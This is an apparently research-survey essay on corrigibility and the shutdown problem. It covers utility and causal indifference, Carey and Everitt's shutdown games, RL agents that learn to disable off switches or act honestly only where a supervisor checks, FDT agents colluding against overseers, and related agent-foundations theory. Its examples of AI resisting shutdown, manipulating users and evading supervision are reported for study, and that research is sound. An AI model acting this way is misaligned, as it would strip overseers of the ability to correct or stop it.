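The paper's main proposal adjusts the reward as prospects change. It adapts an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, which imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator and an AI that doesn't care whether the explosives go off. Armstrong also co-wrote "Corrigibility". If the programmers press the button, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on its first action $a_1$:

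$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1]$$

The correction makes both outcomes equally good for the agent in expectation. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button and will not give up anything to change the probability that they do. Until they press it, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises $U_N$ and believes nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues also describe two failures that this belief causes.

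The first concerns successors. Suppose the agent is writing software for a crane. The project is worth 100 without a stop function and 99 with one, because the function takes time to write. If the programmers press the button, $U_S$ is 0 if the crane stops and −1,000 if it doesn't. Without the stop function, the correction is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the agent still gets 100 if the programmers press the button and the crane carries on. With the function, it gets 99. The agent therefore leaves the function out, however much damage the crane might cause.

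In the second failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", the old objection that an agent following evidential decision theory prefers the action that would be the best news.

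They thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the second failure. The first seemed harder to fix, because compensating the agent for a shutdown is central to the method. They were also unsure how much effort an agent should put into keeping itself and its successors easy to shut down. An agent that put this above everything else might waste its resources repeatedly checking its own button. They concluded that the problem was still "wide-open".

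### A shutdown game

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, published at UAI, put the problem into a causal influence diagram. Carey calls such models shutdown games in his thesis. Each contains the path

*D*₁ → … → *H* → … → *D*₂ → … → *S* → … → *U*

The agent first makes decision *D*₁, which may influence the user's request *H*. It then makes decision *D*₂, which may influence whether it shuts down. *H* = 0 means that the user requests shutdown, and *S* = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. *U* is the user's utility, which Soares and colleagues did not include in their model. A policy is beneficial if the user's expected utility is at least 0, a neutral level.

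Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The conversation is worth 1 for half its users and −1 for the other half, and stopping is worth 0. The chatbot can first mislead users about whether the conversation is good for them. Users who know the truth ask to continue if they benefit and to stop if they don't, while misled users ask for the opposite.

| Policy | User who benefits | User who is harmed | Average utility |
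|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth and obey | Continues: 1 | Stops: 0 | 0.5 |
| Mislead and obey | Stops: 0 | Continues: −1 | −0.5 |
| Mislead and do the opposite of what the user asks | Continues: 1 | Stops: 0 | 0.5 |

The second chatbot follows every instruction and still harms its users. It is obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense, which requires only that

$$P^\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

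The do-operator makes this cover requests that the user would never actually make.

Their definition of **vigilance** rules out the second chatbot. A user is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her, on average, given what she can observe and how the agent will really behave:

$$\text{if } \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0} - U \mid o] > 0, \text{ then } H = 0.$$

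Here *o* is the information available to her, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility she would get if the agent shut down. A misled user who is harmed asks the agent to continue, which gives her −1, although stopping would give her 0. The agent must ensure that its user is vigilant with probability 1, so the second chatbot fails.

An agent could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over an electricity network, so that the user's utility is −5 if the agent stays on and −10 if it is switched off. A vigilant user would leave it on. Carey and Everitt therefore also require **caution**, which means that the user's expected utility would be at least 0 if the agent shut down.

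An agent that is obedient, cautious and ensures vigilance is **shutdown instructable**, and every such agent is beneficial. When shutting down is better for the user, she asks for it and the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The agent's policy is therefore at least as good for her as always shutting down, which is worth at least 0 because the agent is cautious.

The guarantee concerns averages, and it allows more deception than Carey and Everitt suggest. They say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by deceiving the user or withholding information. But suppose users depend on the chatbot to tell them whether the conversation is good for them, and it always says yes. If half the users gain 3 by continuing and half lose 1, the average gain is 1. A user who continues therefore counts as vigilant, although half the users would have stopped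 if they had known the truth. Carey and Everitt do acknowledge that the guarantee allows other kinds of manipulation, such as when an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

### Doing what the user needs without being told

The third chatbot is **shutdown aligned**. It shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the user, regardless of what she asks. If it is also cautious, it is beneficial. Shutdown alignment needs less supervision than instructability because the agent can infer what the user wants without waiting for an instruction.

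Every shutdown instructable agent is also shutdown aligned. A shutdown aligned agent is instructable only if it is cautious, does not shut down indiscriminately, controls whether shutdown happens, and is sufficiently uncertain about the user's values. Even then, it is only "weakly" instructable, which means it obeys the requests that actually occur but might disobey others.

The difference matters if the user comes to care only about the chatbot doing as she asks. The third chatbot still does the opposite, so she would be better off if it shut down.

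Alexander Turner had proposed a test for this in a 2020 Alignment Forum post. An agent is non-obstructive if, for a range of goals the user might have, leaving it on is no worse for her than shutting it down. Michael Dennis suggested in a forum comment that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt turn his suggestion into one of their paper's main results, a theorem that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change to the user's goals and behaviour that preserves her vigilance.

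### Which algorithms work

Carey and Everitt compare four algorithms:

| Algorithm | What the agent does | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Maximises a utility that compensates it for shutdown requests | Weakly shutdown instructable | Indifference keeps the user vigilant; the agent can still obey after its first decision; caution is automatic |
| Causal indifference | Prepares for both requests as if it couldn't influence which one it gets | Shutdown instructable | Indifference keeps the user vigilant and the agent cautious; an obedient policy exists |
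| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Maximises the user's utility while learning what she values | Shutdown aligned | It learns her values with certainty, knows what she observes and controls shutdown; she never requests shutdown needlessly |
| Constrained optimisation | Maximises any objective subject to obedience, vigilance and caution | Shutdown instructable | A shutdown instructable policy exists |

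Causal indifference comes from a 2016 Alignment Forum post by Jessica Taylor. It replaces conditioning on the button with intervening on it. With *H* = 1 as a request to continue, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

This fixes both earlier failures. The crane software now scores 99 + 0 = 99 with the stop function and 100 − 1,000 = −900 without it, so the agent includes the function. The agent also learns nothing about the coin from an intervention on the button, so normal operation is worth 5 with or without the arm.

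But an agent with no incentive to influence a shutdown request may still influence it as a side effect. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, manipulating the operator helps the agent with its normal task and makes her less likely to request shutdown. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her and then obey her. Her average utility is −1/4, which is worse than if they had shut down.

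CIRL fails when the agent has the wrong model of its user. In another counterexample, an operator wants one of three things, and the agent can manipulate her into reporting the wrong one. An agent that knows exactly how manipulation distorts her report can infer what she wants from it and give it to her. If the agent is wrong about the distortion, its policy is worth −2/3 to her, whereas following her unmanipulated report would have been worth 2/3.

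Constrained optimisation gives the strongest guarantee because its constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability. But checking vigilance and caution requires the user's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt concede that an agent with that function could maximise it directly and would have little need for instructions. They suggest approximating vigilance by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, and caution by favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

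### Learning under a supervisor who intervenes

A reinforcement learning agent may never represent its off switch, and whether it learns to resist shutdown depends partly on its training algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds one function to the standard model. The function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the probability that action *a* actually happens in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. A supervisor who stops a robot changes this function, as does damage to the robot's motors.

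Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching its goal, but halfway there a supervisor stops it half the time, leaving it with nothing. Disabling the off switch first costs 2. The robot's algorithm estimates the value of a step partly from what it expects to do next:

- **Q-learning** assumes that the best available action comes next. It values the direct route at 10 and disabling the switch at 8, so it leaves the switch alone.
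- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the action that its own policy would choose, and also ends up valuing the direct route at 10.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that actually happened, including the supervisor's stops. It values the direct route at 5, so it disables the switch.
- **Evolution strategies** compare whole policies by their total reward, so they also favour disabling the switch.

Langlois and Everitt prove that the first two algorithms learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, provided they try every action in every state infinitely often. This matched their experiments on a small grid, where the first two algorithms left the off switch alone and the other two disabled it.

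Another experiment gave the agents a task with a flaw they could exploit for extra reward. Each agent chose whether to act in a simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ended up in the one it had not chosen. In the simulation, completing the task honestly earned 0 and exploiting the flaw earned 1. In reality, these earned 2 and 3. Whenever an agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what it would do in the simulation and, if it would exploit the flaw there, aborted the real task with a penalty of 3.

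| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and worked honestly would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

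Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In a third experiment, drinking a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made its later actions mostly random. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky because they acted as if the random actions would not happen, while the two that had disabled the switch avoided the whisky.

This work generalises a result about interruptions that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong published at UAI in 2016. So Armstrong, a co-author of "Corrigibility", had published on a version of the shutdown problem there seven years before "Human Control".

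### What a solution has to guarantee

MIRI holds that an agent should want its successors to be easy to shut down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* similarly requires that an AI want to preserve its switch, and what the switch does, even if it can modify itself. Carey and Everitt keep the requirement about successors but not the one about what the agent wants. They count an agent as shut down (*S* = 0) only if all its subagents have shut down, so an agent that leaves a copy of itself running has disobeyed the instruction to shut down, whatever its reasons for making the copy.

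Carey and Everitt's approach makes the property easier to test, because nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises utility. But whoever applies the definition has to recognise every subagent and know what counts as shutting down, a problem neither paper solves. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through putting up a building should drop its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or stay partly active for days to take the building apart.

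The toaster argument also applies to constrained optimisation. If the designers' measure of vigilance were slightly wrong, an agent maximising some other objective would benefit from finding policies that met the measure but left the user misinformed. Soares and colleagues wanted to remove that motive, whereas Carey and Everitt's algorithm relies on the designers specifying the constraint correctly.

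Langlois and Everitt's model doesn't include successors. A Q-learning agent that plans as if nobody will intervene has no reason to give its successors an off switch, a weakness it shares with utility indifference.

### The problem in philosophy journals

Thornley (2024) published *The shutdown problem* in the peer-reviewed journal *Philosophical Studies*. He had entered an earlier version in an alignment prize contest, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute also issued the article as a working paper. He presents the problem as an example of "constructive decision theory", which asks how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. He also counts "Corrigibility" and "Human Control" as examples.

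Thornley proves three theorems, each with its own technical conditions. First, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to make them press it. Second, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Third, patient agents will give up something of value now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up. If preventing a press ten steps from now is worth 100 units of value, an agent that discounts each step by 10% would give up to about 35 units today, and one that discounts by 1% would give up to about 90.

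These theorems cover more agents than MIRI's because they don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent may even have a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it prefers neither and may still prefer neither after one is slightly improved. An indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option.

Any agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley proposes examining each condition to see whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would help keep the agent easy to shut down. At first glance, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. His standard is narrower than MIRI's, since it doesn't require an agent to repair its button or to remain correctable as it modifies itself and builds subagents.

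*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) recommends giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which deliberately gives up MIRI's third condition. If such an AI learned to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent with this goal might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but Goldstein argues the problem is less serious than they thought.

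## Which agent foundations problems lie outside the causal framework?

"Embedded Agency" describes four groups of problems for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. A causal influence diagram excludes most of them by assumption, because whoever draws it stands outside the system, already has a list of variables, can work out every consequence of the model, and treats the agent as separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant do not discuss influence diagrams, so matching their problems to these assumptions is an interpretation. Decision theory is only partly excluded, because the causal group has tried to represent decision problems of this kind in a graph.

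### Choosing from inside the world

In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a program designed to get as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own source code and the rules of its small world. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

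The trouble comes from the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If a proof of this statement exists, the program will find it and take the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a program that can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement itself. So the program finds a proof and takes the $5.

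Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain to take the $10, the other option has a probability of zero, and calculating what would follow from it means dividing zero by zero. The agent could occasionally act at random to learn what each option leads to, but a random act can have different consequences from a habitual one. For example, suppose an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read her source code. She might go unpunished for one random theft, but the interviewer wouldn't hire her if she had a policy of stealing.

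In a CID, the problem disappears because the modeller is outside the system. The diagram leaves the decision node without a function, so both options stay open and the modeller can see that one yields $5 and the other $10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can consider plugging in different agents has already separated the agent from "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and they consider that separation most of the difficulty. They argue that nobody can yet say formally what a decision-maker inside the world is doing when it considers an option it won't take, though they don't expect real AI systems to take the smaller bill.

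### Models smaller than the world

The second group, embedded world-models, concerns how an agent can represent a world larger than itself. A textbook Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete hypotheses about the world, one of which is true, and rules out the others as evidence arrives. An agent inside the world is too small to store even one complete hypothesis. It has to use a rough description, with tables and chairs instead of particles, and move to another level of description when the rough one fails. It may also discover that a better theory doesn't include something it values, which Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis.

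A CID avoids these problems by fixing the variables in advance. The recommender's diagram has a node for the user's opinion, and no calculation on the diagram can show that "opinion" was the wrong concept.

An agent with the right model may still not know what follows from it. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Structural causal models don't represent this logical uncertainty, because the theory treats every calculation as already done.

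### Successors and parts

Robust delegation, the third group, is about passing goals to a more capable agent, which may be a new system or the agent's own future self. The first agent has to trust the second without being able to predict what it will do. Standard decision theory can't express this kind of trust because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent, if it knew that its successor would act rationally, would also know exactly what the successor would do. Causal incentive analysis has the same limitation because it also assumes away logical uncertainty. "Human Control" can require every subagent to shut down, but it can't describe an agent that is unsure whether a smarter subagent would.

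Other parts of robust delegation fit causal diagrams well. One is Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish several ways this can happen, one of them explicitly causal. For example, umbrellas and rain go together, but carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. They also praise a 2017 paper by Everitt, Hutter and others for showing how much depends on where feedback comes from. If feedback about a state of the world comes from that state, corruption can make the state look better than it is, but feedback from elsewhere can correct the error. The Causal Incentives Working Group has since published work on reward tampering and on optimising engagement without manipulating the user.

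The fourth group, subsystem alignment, arises because an agent has parts. A search for a good solution may find one that itself searches for solutions, using an objective of its own. Demski and Garrabrant call such a solution a mesa-optimiser. Evolution, for instance, selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. A mesa-optimiser might also behave well only until training ends, and testing can't fully rule this out. For programs that print 1 for a while and eventually print a disastrous 0, the longest possible wait before the 0 grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

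In a CID, the agent is separate from its environment and has no internal structure. Its goal is represented by the utility nodes, so the diagram cannot represent a conflict within the agent. An analyst who suspects such a conflict can draw several agents, as the causal group did for the actor and the critic, but must already know which parts to treat as separate agents. The algorithms in "Discovering Agents" can find unlabelled decisions, though only among the variables the modeller included.

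### Newcomb's problem

The causal group has come closest to MIRI's questions in decision theory. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

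Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, conditional on the agent taking it. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.99, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the action count. The choice can't change what is already in the box, so if the chance that the box is full is *p*, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

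*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third answer. An agent should treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Two working calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor computes the same function as the agent, so the prediction depends on what the function outputs. If the output is "one box", the million is probably there. Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore gives the same expected values as evidential theory, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and recommends taking one.

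Functional decision theory (FDT) and evidential decision theory recommend different actions when a correlation doesn't come from anyone's reasoning. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking does smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on what her decision function outputs.

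Defenders of causal decision theory reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could invent a problem to reward any bad theory, such as a theory that picks the first option alphabetically. But they consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor rewards people for what they will choose, however they arrive at the choice.

### Where each theory intervenes

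*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, which Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015, had already noted that Pearl's interventions can formalise causal decision theory. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, extend this to the other two theories by adding mechanism variables. Let *D* be the agent's decision, *P* the prediction and *U* the money. The decision rule $\tilde D$ determines the decision, and it also affects how the predictor makes her prediction, $\tilde P$:

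$\tilde D$ → *D* → *U*

$\tilde D$ → $\tilde P$ → *P* → *U*

Each theory evaluates an option by a different operation on this graph:

- **Evidential:** $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d]$. Learning the decision reveals something about the rule, and so about the prediction and the money.
- **Causal:** $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D=d)]$. The intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision says nothing about the prediction.
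- **Functional:** $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$. Changing the rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

If the agent has made observations, the evidential and causal calculations condition on them but the functional one does not. This affects the choice when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if she expects the agent to take just that box after seeing it full. An evidential agent who sees the million learns nothing more about it from her own choice, so she takes both boxes. A functional agent leaves the $1,000. Because the predictor nearly always fills the box for functional agents, they win $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for the others. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it chooses a rule without conditioning on what the agent has seen.

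Updatelessness alone does not explain all of FDT's behaviour. To cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, FDT also needs a graph in which the intervention changes what the shared source code does everywhere, so that the copy's rule changes too. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as logical causality, as opposed to the physical kind. With both distinctions in place there are six theories:

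| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, but updating on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

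This result is useful for agent foundations because it splits FDT into two ideas that people can accept or reject separately. The two distinctions simplify three that Garrabrant had discussed informally on LessWrong, and he is thanked in the acknowledgements for feedback.

The graph also shows when a decision problem involving predictions is well defined. Suppose an agent sees whether the million is there, then takes one box if it is missing and both boxes if it is present. Any prediction she can see will be wrong. If the prediction depends on her decision and her decision depends on the prediction, the graph has a loop. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making predictions depend on the decision *rule*, for instance on what the agent would do if she saw a full box.

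Their concern is practical because developers can copy AI systems and inspect their code, so such systems may often face choices like these. Some safety proposals have AI agents police one another, in the hope that each does best by exposing the others. Agents that reason as FDT recommends might instead cooperate against their overseers.

### What the graph takes as given

MacDermott and colleagues ask how an agent could learn the graph that each decision theory needs. For evidential decision theory, the agent could watch similar agents and record what they chose and received. For causal decision theory, it could assign actions to similar agents at random, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. For functional decision theory (FDT), nobody can run an experiment in which a piece of source code computes something different everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues can't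 say how an FDT agent would learn its graph, even in principle, and they conclude that FDT "has an epistemic problem".

Yudkowsky and Soares made much the same point six years earlier. Their formula takes a graph of logical dependencies as an input, and they call learning this graph from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory (FDT). The mechanised graph shows where this difficulty lies, but the modeller still has to decide whether an arrow runs from one program's rule to its copy's, and that arrow determines whether a functional agent cooperates.

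MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by using updateless evidential theory, which needs only ordinary statistics and agrees with FDT in all three cases in the table. They think the two theories differ only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, including for analysing the incentives of machine learning systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably object, because they use the smoking lesion to show that FDT is better than evidential theory.

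When the paper appeared, the group had not yet done such an analysis, and its incentive results covered only agents that use causal decision theory. An incentive that a CID shows as absent is therefore absent only for an agent that reasons causally.

### Probabilities for logical facts

Logical induction addresses uncertainty about mathematical statements, which a causal model leaves out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents for "the billionth digit of π is 7" means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 10%. The reasoner revises its prices as it has more time to think.

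Ordinary probability theory would require every true statement of arithmetic to have a price of $1 from the start, which no computer program can achieve. The logical induction criterion is weaker. It requires, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can run efficiently can earn unlimited profits from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. If shares in statements about the digits of π cost 10 cents but paid out half the time, simply buying them would make money forever, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually raise the price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner learns patterns faster than it can prove them, and comes to trust its own reasoning.

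A causal model can assign a probability to rain but cannot represent a reasoner who is still working out what its own model implies. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account, offers a theory of what good reasoning would look like. It compares its method with Solomonoff's uncomputable ideal of prediction rather than with the efficient algorithms people run on Bayesian networks. The theory does not supply the graph that FDT is missing. It can assign a probability to "my program outputs *one box*", but that probability does not determine what else would change if the output were different.

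### Causality without given variables

Pearl's methods can often infer causal order from statistics, but Garrabrant (2021) points out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that the analyst must first be given a collection of variables. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom is reasoning with the wrong variables, and she can't discover this by collecting more data about them. Garrabrant wants to start with only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

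He illustrates the idea with a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Suppose an observer finds these frequencies:

| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| **Green** | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Other variables are possible besides the obvious ones, colour and number. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, we can call a symbol "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. We can then describe every symbol by its colour and whether it is grue, without mentioning its number. The four outcomes form a two-by-two grid in three ways, each with a different pair of variables as its axes.

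Seven in ten symbols of each colour are 1s, so colour and number are independent. Grueness is correlated with colour, since seven in ten blue symbols are grue, compared with three in ten green ones. Garrabrant takes this as a sign that colour and number are more basic and that grueness is computed from them.

The proof uses a variable's *history*, the smallest set of independent factors that determines it. Colour and number are independent, so their histories share no factors. A symbol's number and whether it is grue together determine its colour, so every factor in the history of colour must be in the history of number or the history of grueness. None is in the history of number, so all of them are in the history of grueness. By the same argument, every factor in the history of number is also in the history of grueness. The history of grueness therefore contains both of the other histories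 and is larger than either, which is what Garrabrant means by saying that colour and number come earlier. An analyst given only colour and grueness would see a correlation but could not tell which came first.

The inference assumes that the independence is not a coincidence. If 0 and 1 were equally common, half the blue symbols and half the green ones would be grue. Colour would then be independent of grueness too, and the frequencies would no longer favour number over grueness.

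*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory further and compares it directly with causal graphs. It shows that graphs fail when one variable is an exact function of others, as happens whenever a model contains two levels of description. For example, a model of a gas might include the energies of all the particles, the temperature (their average) and the reading on a noisy thermometer. Given the temperature, the reading is independent of the energies. Given the energies, the reading is also independent of the temperature, because the energies determine the temperature. Under the rules of d-separation, these two independences together imply that the reading is independent of both the energies and the temperature, which is false. No causal graph can therefore represent exactly the right independences.

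This also affects incentive analysis. Suppose a controller observes every particle's energy and has a utility that depends on the temperature. Showing it the temperature would be worthless, but the graph has an open path from temperature to utility, so the criterion for value of information allows an incentive. The criterion is correct about the graph, but the graph cannot record that the temperature follows exactly from what the controller already sees.

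In a factored space model, every variable is a function of independent background factors, which are similar to the exogenous variables of an SCM. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. They extend the result to independence given a third variable, and the soundness and completeness theorem for d-separation follows as a special case. Any causal graph can be turned into a factored space model with the same independences, but the reverse is not always possible.

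The theory is more general than Pearl's account in how it treats variables, but less complete. The 2024 paper's main contributions concern independence and order. It doesn't claim a new account of interventions, which most of the causal group's incentive definitions rely on. The number of factorisations also grows very quickly, from 1,681 for a set of 8 outcomes to more than 4 × 10²¹ for a set of 24. Garrabrant didn't know whether an algorithm could always decide which conclusions about time follow from a given list of independences. Someone still has to supply the set of possible outcomes, so an agent that discovered an outcome nobody had thought of would be outside this theory too.

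### Did the causal group leave out the hard part?

Demski and Garrabrant give the strongest reasons for thinking so, although they criticize standard theories of rational agency in general, not the causal group specifically. They argue that separating an agent from its world is an approximation that gets worse as AI systems get smarter. If the basic concepts don't apply to agents like Emmy, theorems that use those concepts may not either. Carey's objection to "Discovering Agents", that physical systems don't come with their mechanisms already marked, has a similar form.

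Members of the group, including Everitt, have mostly defended the more modest aim of clarifying concepts, and have acknowledged assuming, among other things, causal decision theory, perfect rationality and a known graph. Demski and Garrabrant compare agent foundations to science and more applied alignment research to engineering, and they call much of the applied work excellent.

The group's choice looks right for a recommender system. The engineer stands outside the system, chose its objective and can name the variables that worry her, so the assumptions are close to true and the criteria give her a usable answer. The assumptions are much less likely to hold for a system that reasons about its own code, predicts its evaluators or builds successors, which are the systems the group's forum posts warn about.

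The criticism that the causal framework assumes away the hard part is fairest for embedded world-models and subsystem alignment, where the analyst's diagram already contains what the agent would have to work out. It is less fair for decision theory, where MacDermott and colleagues traced the difficulty to the logical graph, which MIRI's researchers had also failed to supply. Agent foundations research has also made its clearest formal progress by narrowing the question. Logical induction leaves out action, and finite factored sets start from a fixed list of outcomes.

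## How do the standards of definition, proof and review compare?

A theorem about influence diagrams can be correct even if the diagram someone applies it to is wrong. A reviewer can check the theorem from the paper alone, but checking the diagram requires knowing how the system works. Kenton and colleagues found problems with the diagrams in the causal group's earlier papers, while the group found a mistake in a theorem from older work.

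### A criterion from 1999

In "Agent Incentives", Everitt and colleagues had to show how their completeness proof for value of information differed from the one Nielsen and Jensen had attempted in 1999. The two criteria test whether an observation *X* is d-separated from the utilities that the decision *D* can affect, but they condition on different variables. Writing **Pa**ᴰ for the agent's observations, the two sets are:

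$$\text{1999: } \mathbf{Pa}^D \qquad\qquad \text{2021: } (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

*X* is one of the agent's observations, so the 1999 set contains *X*. Since d-separation treats a path as blocked if one of its endpoints is in the set, the older criterion, taken literally, classifies every observation as worthless. Removing *X* from the set would not be enough, because the path from *X* through the decision to the utility would then be open for every observation, and the criterion would never rule anything out. Also adding the decision to the set closes that path.

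The 1999 proof also had a gap. Nielsen and Jensen inferred that *X* is useful from the fact that the probabilities of different utilities depend on it. This inference can fail. Suppose *X* shows whether an investment will pay exactly 5, or either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The average is 5 in both cases, so an agent that maximises expected utility gains nothing by learning *X*. Everitt and colleagues avoid this mistake with the coin models described earlier. Two teams independently reached the same completeness result in 2020, and their agreement is a stronger check on it than a referee's report could be. One of the teams, Lee and Bareinboim, also gave a criterion for problems with several decisions.

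### The recommender that could still polarise

The recommender redesign in the same paper rewards predicted clicks instead of real ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that two different systems fit its diagram, and that one of them still influences users in a goal-directed way. A correct proof about the diagram therefore leaves open whether a system that fits it will influence users this way.

The difference is in how engineers obtain the click predictor. As Everitt and colleagues had warned, the redesign works only if the predictor bases its output on the user's original opinions. But engineers commonly train such predictors on records of which posts past users saw and clicked, and those records already include the posts' effect on users' opinions.

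The earlier example, in which polarising posts agitate six users in ten who would otherwise stay calm, shows why this matters. Suppose those six stop reacting, and the engineers train both systems again:

| Predictor | Do polarising posts change opinions? | Predicted clicks, ordinary post | Predicted clicks, polarising post | Recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | 0.48 | 0.38 | Ordinary |
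| Original opinions | No | 0.48 | 0.38 | Ordinary |
| Past clicks | Yes | 0.48 | 0.62 | Polarising |
| Past clicks | No | 0.48 | 0.38 | Ordinary |

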